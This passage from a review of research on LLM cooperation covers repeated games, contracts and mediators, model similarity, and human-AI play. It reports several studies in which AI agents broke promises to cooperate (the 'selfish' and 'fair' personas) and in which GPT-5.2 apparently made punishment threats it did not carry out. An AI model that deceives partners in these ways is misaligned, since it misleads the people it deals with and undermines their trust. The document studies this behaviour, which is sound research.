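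Pairs that included Llama-3-8B averaged between 0.07 and 0.09 on the researchers' scale from 0 (mutual defection) to 2 (mutual cooperation). At those scores, the larger model could have cooperated in only about three of the 50 rounds. It quickly stopped cooperating and lost few points to the defector, but both players ended with far fewer points than steady cooperation would have earned.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos call defection "contagious", which is a stronger claim than their design supports. Each match involved two models and started without a history, so they didn't test whether a larger model that had met a defector would then defect against another model. The larger models' cooperation also depended on the words used for the options. The result is still a good reason to test models in mixed pairs before putting them in a team, because the problem didn't appear when the larger models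 played copies of themselves.

Successful coordination can also obscure which player benefits more. In the Battle of the Sexes, eleven of the twelve pairings settled mostly or entirely on the opera, which the first player preferred, even though the second player's prompt showed that football would give it a higher payoff. The opera was also listed first, so the models may have chosen it just for that reason.

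### Contracts, mediators and reputations

If models defect by default, a designer can change the rules they play under. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four such changes, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash (with and without reasoning). The models played four social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs above, and were again told to maximise their own points.

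- **Contract:** players agree on payments that depend on their actions. If a lone defector has to pay the partner 2 points, defecting against a cooperator earns 3 − 2 = 1 and cooperating earns 2. Cooperating with a defector earns 0 + 2 = 2, compared with 1 for defecting too, so cooperating is always better.
- **Mediator:** players may let a third party move for them under a published rule. One such rule is to cooperate if both players delegate, and to defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. Delegating then never earns less than defecting.
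- **Repetition:** the same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round. As in the games with uncertain endings described earlier, this makes cooperating worthwhile if one defection ends cooperation for good.
- **Reputation:** players change partners every round but can see what each new partner did before. One version also shows how the partner's earlier partners had behaved.

For contracts and mediators, each model proposed a version and the players voted on the proposals. Tewolde and colleagues prove that under each arrangement, selfish players can sustain any outcome that they all prefer to an equilibrium of the original game. For this to hold, reputation needs its more detailed version, and both repetition and reputation need a high enough chance of another round. Universal defection remains an equilibrium, so the theorem doesn't predict which outcome the models will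 reach.

In the table, 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

| Arrangement | Equal numbers of each model | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, longer history | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's own history | 0.32 | not calculated |
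| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the models did best where they could easily see how the rules had changed their incentives. A contract states the new payoffs, while a reputation is a list of past moves that a model has to interpret. The models interpreted these lists badly. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. They also cooperated more when future rounds were less likely, although a selfish player would then have less reason to cooperate. By contrast, in a human experiment that Tewolde and colleagues cite, which used a somewhat different game, people gave more when kindness passed between changing partners than when it went back and forth between the same two.

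Tewolde warns that the ranking applies to these particular implementations. A reputation system with an agreed rule for judging past behaviour might do better.

The averages also combine unequal scores from different models. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than each player would get if all cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. Contracts move points between players, so one model can gain from another's generosity, and Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice". Someone who deploys a model for a client should therefore check that model's score as well as the group's.

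The simulation changed how common each model was, but the models themselves did not learn. Without any arrangement to support cooperation, GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, died out. With repetition, mediators or contracts, selection instead made the models that failed to cooperate less common. Selection could also reduce the variety of models, as in the public goods game with contracts, where three of the six models eventually lost out to the others.

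### The cost of making a team alike

Variety matters when a team needs new ideas. Potter and colleagues also gave their pairs four creative tasks: a story, a fictional biography, a haiku and the benefits of a vacation. Both models listed ideas, then each wrote its own answer using the combined list. The researchers collected ten answers per pair and used a classifier to count how many were really different.

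Pairs of more similar models produced fewer distinct answers in all four tasks, although the size and statistical certainty of the effect varied. The effect was largest for haiku, where a rise in CKA from 0 to 1 predicted 3.4 fewer distinct poems out of ten. Answer quality did not consistently rise or fall with similarity. In more similar pairs, each model's answer also stayed closer to what it had written from its own ideas alone.

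*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) found that similarity can also be a handicap in games. In the study, 301 people and 16 models answered twelve open questions, such as naming any city. One group only had to give a valid answer, another was rewarded for matching an unseen partner, and a third was rewarded for giving a different answer from their partner. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer, in per cent.

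| Pair | No reward for either | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14 | 31 | 4 |
| Two copies of the same model | 58 | 72 | 27 |
| Average over all pairs of models | 36 | 52 | 8 |

The models changed their answers when they had to match a partner instead of just repeating their favourites. They answered "1" 5.8% of the time when asked for any positive number, but 78.8% of the time when they had to match. They therefore treated matching as a different problem from simply answering, as people do, and were much better at it. When they had to differ, they also wrote about choosing obscure answers, but copies of the same model often chose the same one.

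Ballestero and colleagues illustrate how hiring can suffer when AIs rely on the same information. In their example, two firms use AI to screen job applicants, half of whom are highly productive. Each AI can study either the applicants' CVs or their letters, which are equally informative. If one AI reads CVs and the other reads letters, 73% of the people each firm hires are highly productive. If both read the same source, the figure falls to 69% because they make the same mistakes about the same people.

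When copies of a model had to give different answers, telling each one that its partner was an exact copy reduced matches by only 2 percentage points. Having each copy list up to 100 valid answers and pick one at random reduced matches to 12%. Pairing different models reduced them to 8% without special instructions, but it also lowered success from 72% to 52% when the goal was to match. The better team therefore depends on whether its members have to agree on an answer or avoid making the same mistake.

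## Cooperation between people and AI models

Two copies of a model often make the same choice without coordinating, but a person and a model have less in common. The person may treat a situation as one for taking turns, while the model treats it as one for sticking to a single option. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of mismatch in *Playing repeated games with large language models*. They had GPT-4 and four other models from 2022 and 2023 play ten-round games against each other and against scripted partners, then had GPT-4 play against 195 people.

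### GPT-4 with a partner who slips and a partner who takes turns

In one repeated Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, players got 8 points each if both cooperated and 5 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the other player got 0. GPT-4 played ten rounds with a scripted partner that defected in the first round and cooperated in the rest. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and then defected in all the others, finishing with 90 points to its partner's 10. If GPT-4 had instead copied its partner's previous move after the first round, both would have finished with 74.

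GPT-4's choice to keep defecting after its partner defected once was sensible for a player who wants only points, because this partner never retaliated. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance that the partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in every round. But a person who slipped once might well retaliate against nine defections, leaving both players with 5 points a round instead of 8. GPT-4 started cooperating again when the prompt mentioned that players sometimes make mistakes. Being told this also makes people more forgiving.

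The other main game was the Battle of the Sexes. If both players chose the same event, the one who preferred it got 10 points and the other got 7. If they chose different events, neither got any. People who play this game repeatedly often take turns, so the researchers programmed a partner that alternated between the two events, starting with GPT-4's favourite. GPT-4 chose its favourite every time, so it matched its partner in only half the rounds. Both players scored less than they would have if GPT-4 had alternated too, so self-interest can't explain its choices.

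Neither result depended much on the wording. The researchers changed the order and names of the options, the currency and the cover story, and GPT-4 still rarely forgave and never alternated. When they shifted the payoffs step by step until GPT-4 had reason to prefer the other event, it switched to that event and kept choosing it just as rigidly.

### A mismatch, round by round

Suppose a person who prefers ballet plays this game with a model that prefers football. The person expects to take turns and politely starts with football, but the model picks football every time. The person's points come first in each pair of payoffs.

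| Round | Person chooses | Model chooses | Payoffs | Payoffs if both took turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Football | Football | 7, 10 | 7, 10 |
| 2 | Ballet | Football | 0, 0 | 10, 7 |
| 3 | Football | Football | 7, 10 | 7, 10 |
| 4 | Ballet | Football | 0, 0 | 10, 7 |
| 5 to 10 | Same pattern | Football | 21, 30 | 51, 51 |
| Total | | | 35, 50 | 85, 85 |

Both do worse when their choices don't match. The person could limit the loss by giving in and choosing football every time, which would earn the person 70 points and the model 100. An evaluation that recorded only the model's points would then count its inflexibility as a success.

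### Why predicting the partner helped

GPT-4 could detect that its partner was alternating but didn't use the pattern when choosing its own moves. When Akata and colleagues asked it to predict the partner's next move, it predicted the alternation correctly from round 5 onwards as a player, and from round 3 when it read the same game as an outside observer.

The researchers then told GPT-4 to predict the partner's move and think through the possible outcomes before choosing its own. With this prompt, it began alternating in round 5 and matched its partner in eight of ten rounds. In the example above, the same change would raise the person's total from 35 to 65 and the model's from 50 to 71.

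A likely reason is that, once the model has written that its partner will choose ballet, it only has to compare 7 points for ballet with 0 for football, which doesn't require it to become more generous. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a correct prediction can have the opposite effect, because a player who expects cooperation can earn 10 by defecting and only 8 by cooperating.

More reasoning doesn't always help players coordinate. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos let the open models they tested reason before choosing in coordination games, the second player began to keep choosing its own preferred option, and the pairs matched less often. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) tested two of OpenAI's open models on coordinating without communication. Higher reasoning settings didn't improve their results and sometimes made them worse. GPT-4 may have improved because it was prompted to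 reason about its partner's next move.

The prompt also helped when GPT-4 played with people. Each of the 195 participants played both games, either with ordinary GPT-4 or with the version that predicted first. In the Battle of the Sexes, people matched the predicting version more often and earned more points. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation rose slightly but people's scores did not. People were also more likely to think that the predicting version was human. No participant played with another person, so the experiment didn't test whether the predicting version was as good a partner as a human.

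### Newer models

GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these results are now mainly of historical interest. The closest recent test of forgiveness with human partners is *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), in which 234 people played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, most of them with GPT-5.2 and the rest with each other. After each round, there was an 80% chance of another.

GPT-5.2 nearly always opened with cooperation, and when cooperation broke down, the person had usually defected first. Without chat, the model then punished for an average of 2.4 rounds, while people's averages ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 across conditions. Anwar and Georgalos see this as a sign that GPT-5.2, like GPT-4, is unforgiving. But they also found that tit-for-tat best described the model's play, and tit-for-tat punishes for as long as the partner defects. Some of the long punishments may therefore have been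 responses to people who kept defecting.

Affonso tested the 25 models described earlier using the same prompt structure as Akata and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always cooperated after its partner cooperated, although some of the scripted partners, such as one that chose at random, could defect and later cooperate again. A model that never forgave would have kept defecting against those partners, so this is indirect evidence that Opus 4.6 forgives more readily than GPT-4 did.

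The evidence on turn-taking is less clear. Affonso included an alternating partner in the Battle of the Sexes, but reports only each model's overall coordination rate across six games, which ranged from 62% to 85%. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most of the models it tested, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, failed to establish turn-taking in the Battle of the Sexes.

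In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), pairs of Qwen or Granite models played four games for ten rounds without exchanging messages. Across the four games, 91.5% of the Qwen players and 83.2% of the Granite players switched options after every round. They did this even in Harmony, a game in which one option is always best for both players.

In Snowdrift, a version of Chicken, two players take turns by making opposite choices, so that one stands firm while the other gives way. Among the Qwen pairs that alternated perfectly, 88% switched in step instead of taking turns, so both players stood firm every second round and got the worst joint outcome. A person who saw such a model alternate might think it understood turn-taking, and would find out otherwise only when the payoffs rewarded a different behavior.

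### The machine penalty

People can also cause the mismatch. They tend to cooperate less with machines than with other people, which researchers call the "machine penalty". *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model's persona could remove this penalty. The 1,152 participants played Prisoner's Dilemmas with a new partner in each round, and they always knew whether that partner was a person or a machine. The partners exchanged two rounds of messages before choosing.

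| Persona | Instruction | What the agents did | People's cooperation compared with human partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Help the human partner | Cooperated and kept their promises | Lower |
| Fair | Balance own and shared interests, slightly favouring own | Usually cooperated but sometimes broke a promise | About the same |
| Selfish | Maximise own earnings | Usually defected, often after promising to cooperate | Much lower |

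Unlike the cooperative agents, the fair agents occasionally defected after promising to cooperate, as people do. The fair agents also reached agreements to cooperate more often, and people were then more likely to keep their side of an agreement with a fair agent than with a cooperative one.

People exploited the cooperative agents even though they rated them as more trustworthy, likeable and fair than human partners. The best predictor of people's cooperation was how much they thought other participants were cooperating, which they estimated for a bonus. Those who played with fair agents gave the highest estimates. Among those who played with cooperative agents, some expected other participants to return the agents' cooperation and some expected them to exploit it. The fair agents seem to have made cooperation look normal.

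The experiment doesn't show that broken promises caused the differences in human cooperation. The two were correlated across the three personas, but the personas also wrote different messages. An experimenter could test this by keeping the messages the same and changing only how often the agent breaks its word. Until someone does, it would be rash to build agents that lie occasionally to seem more human.

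In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, people playing with GPT-5.2 with no special persona cooperated in 49% of rounds without chat and in 84% with one conversation before each game. When partners could chat before every round, people cooperated about 8 percentage points more with GPT-5.2 than with another person, though the difference was no longer statistically significant in the last three games.

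The rules of the games may explain why the results differ. Wang and colleagues' participants never had to play again with a partner they had exploited. In Anwar and Georgalos's game, players each got 30 points for mutual cooperation and 17 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 37. Compared with mutual cooperation, a person who defected and then got stuck in mutual defection gained 7 points once and lost 13 in each later round, of which there were four on average. Cooperating with GPT-5.2 was therefore in people's interest, whatever they thought of machines.

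The design also has weaknesses. The researchers ran the chat conditions with GPT-5.2 at one university, and the human pairs and the condition without chat at another. They gave people 120 seconds to chat with GPT-5.2 before each round but 40 seconds with another person. They also didn't test human pairs without chat, so the experiment can't show whether there was a machine penalty without chat.

### Exploiting a cooperative machine

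A person may defect against a machine because they don't trust it, or because they trust it and want to take advantage of it. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025) separated these motives by asking 402 people in a Prisoner's Dilemma to predict their partner's move as well as choose their own. The table shows percentages of all decisions, calculated from their published rates.

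| Decision | Partner labelled human | Partner labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 50.7 | 47.8 |
| Defect, expecting the partner to defect | 34.6 | 30.7 |
| Defect, expecting the partner to cooperate | 14.7 | 21.5 |

The difference in cooperation with human and AI partners is small enough to be due to chance, but people defected for different reasons, which counting only their moves would not show. When the partner was an AI, they were slightly less likely to defect out of distrust and more likely to defect while expecting it to cooperate.

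This willingness to exploit machines isn't universal. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai et al., 2025) compared 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States. Each person played one round of either the Prisoner's Dilemma or a trust game. In the trust game, the first player could end the game with 30 points each or leave the decision to the second player, who chose between 70 each and taking 100 while the first player got nothing. The second player knows the first player has cooperated, so distrust can't be the reason for taking the 100.

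Americans cooperated less with an AI than with a person, while people in Japan cooperated equally with both. Americans felt bad about exploiting a person but not a machine, whereas people in Japan felt much the same about exploiting either. The results in Japan contradicted the researchers' prediction that people there would exploit machines too.

Country may not be the only cause of the difference, because the American data came from an earlier study that recruited participants through a different service. The Japanese data date from 2021, before ChatGPT made conversations with AI familiar, and attitudes in both countries may have changed since.

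### Who gets the machine's money

A person's points in these experiments usually turn into money, but it's often unclear what happens to the machine's points. von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, found that 132 of 160 earlier studies had told participants nothing about this. They ran an experiment with 1,198 people to see whether this information matters. The participants who made decisions repeatedly chose between two ways of dividing money, one of which was better for themselves.

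| Partner | Who receives the partner's money | Unselfish choices (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Person | That person | 29.9 |
| Machine | An uninvolved person | 24.3 |
| Machine | The programmer | 23.5 |
| Machine | Participants weren't told | 14.5 |
| Machine | The machine keeps it | 13.4 |
| Machine | Nobody | 9.4 |

A person playing with a machine faces a different game if nobody receives the machine's earnings, even though the payoff table looks the same. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two people who both cooperate earn 6 in total, and if only one defects, they earn 5. With a machine partner, mutual cooperation earns people only 3, while defecting against a cooperating machine still earns them 5. Someone who wanted people as a group to earn as much as possible would therefore cooperate with a human and defect against the machine.

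Guilt changes in the same way. A player's guilt about exploiting a partner can turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a stag hunt. If exploitation leaves nobody worse off, the player has nothing to feel guilty about and faces a Prisoner's Dilemma again.

The choices in the experiment fit this account. Von Schenk and colleagues estimate that people who were ahead would give up about £0.53 to raise a human partner's payoff by £1, about £0.31 if the partner was a machine earning for a person, and almost nothing if no person benefited. In that last case, they also stopped rewarding kind moves, so conditional cooperation disappeared too.

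Much of what researchers have called a machine penalty may therefore be a reasonable response to a partner that has nothing to lose. This doesn't explain all of it, because people were still about 6 percentage points less generous when a machine was the intermediary between them and a human beneficiary.

People who weren't told where the money went seem to have believed what suited them. After playing, 41.9% of them said nobody received it, compared with 18.2% of people who only read the instructions and had no selfish choice to justify. A company whose AI negotiates for a real client could avoid this by telling the other side who will gain or lose.

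### What to test before relying on a model

A model that cooperates well in one trial may not do so in the next. Gao and Raffo gave small open models a history of play, different descriptions of the game and different opponents, but the models still didn't behave consistently like humans. They recommend checking a model's average choices, how those choices change over time and how it responds to new conditions. The findings above suggest five tests for a model that will have to cooperate with people.

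- Rename the options and leave the payoffs alone. Some of the open models described earlier stopped cooperating reliably when "Cooperate" and "Defect" became "Circle" and "Square".

- Change the payoffs so that a different pattern of play becomes best. GPT-4 changed its favourite event but never took turns, and the Qwen and Granite models alternated even when one option was always best. A model that passes should take turns in the Battle of the Sexes and stop when turn-taking no longer pays.

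- Have a partner defect once and then cooperate for the rest of the game. GPT-4 never cooperated again with such a partner. If the model fails, repeat the test with a note that players sometimes make mistakes, since that was enough to change GPT-4's behaviour.

- Use a game that the model is unlikely to have read about, and have people play it too. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) studied groups whose members repeatedly adjusted their guesses in response to feedback. People generally kept their guesses more stable than the models did. That matters in a mixed group, because a person can't easily adjust to a partner who keeps moving.

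- Ask the model what it expects and intends, then compare its answers with its moves. GPT-4 predicted its partner's turn-taking and ignored it, and steering Qwen towards forgiveness made it sound more forgiving while it sent less money. GPT-5.2 may have a similar gap. When partners could chat before every round, they carried out only half of the 108 threats to punish that were put to the test by a defection. Anwar and Georgalos attribute this to the participants, but by their own figures people made only about 14 threats in that condition, so most of the empty threats must have come from GPT-5.2.
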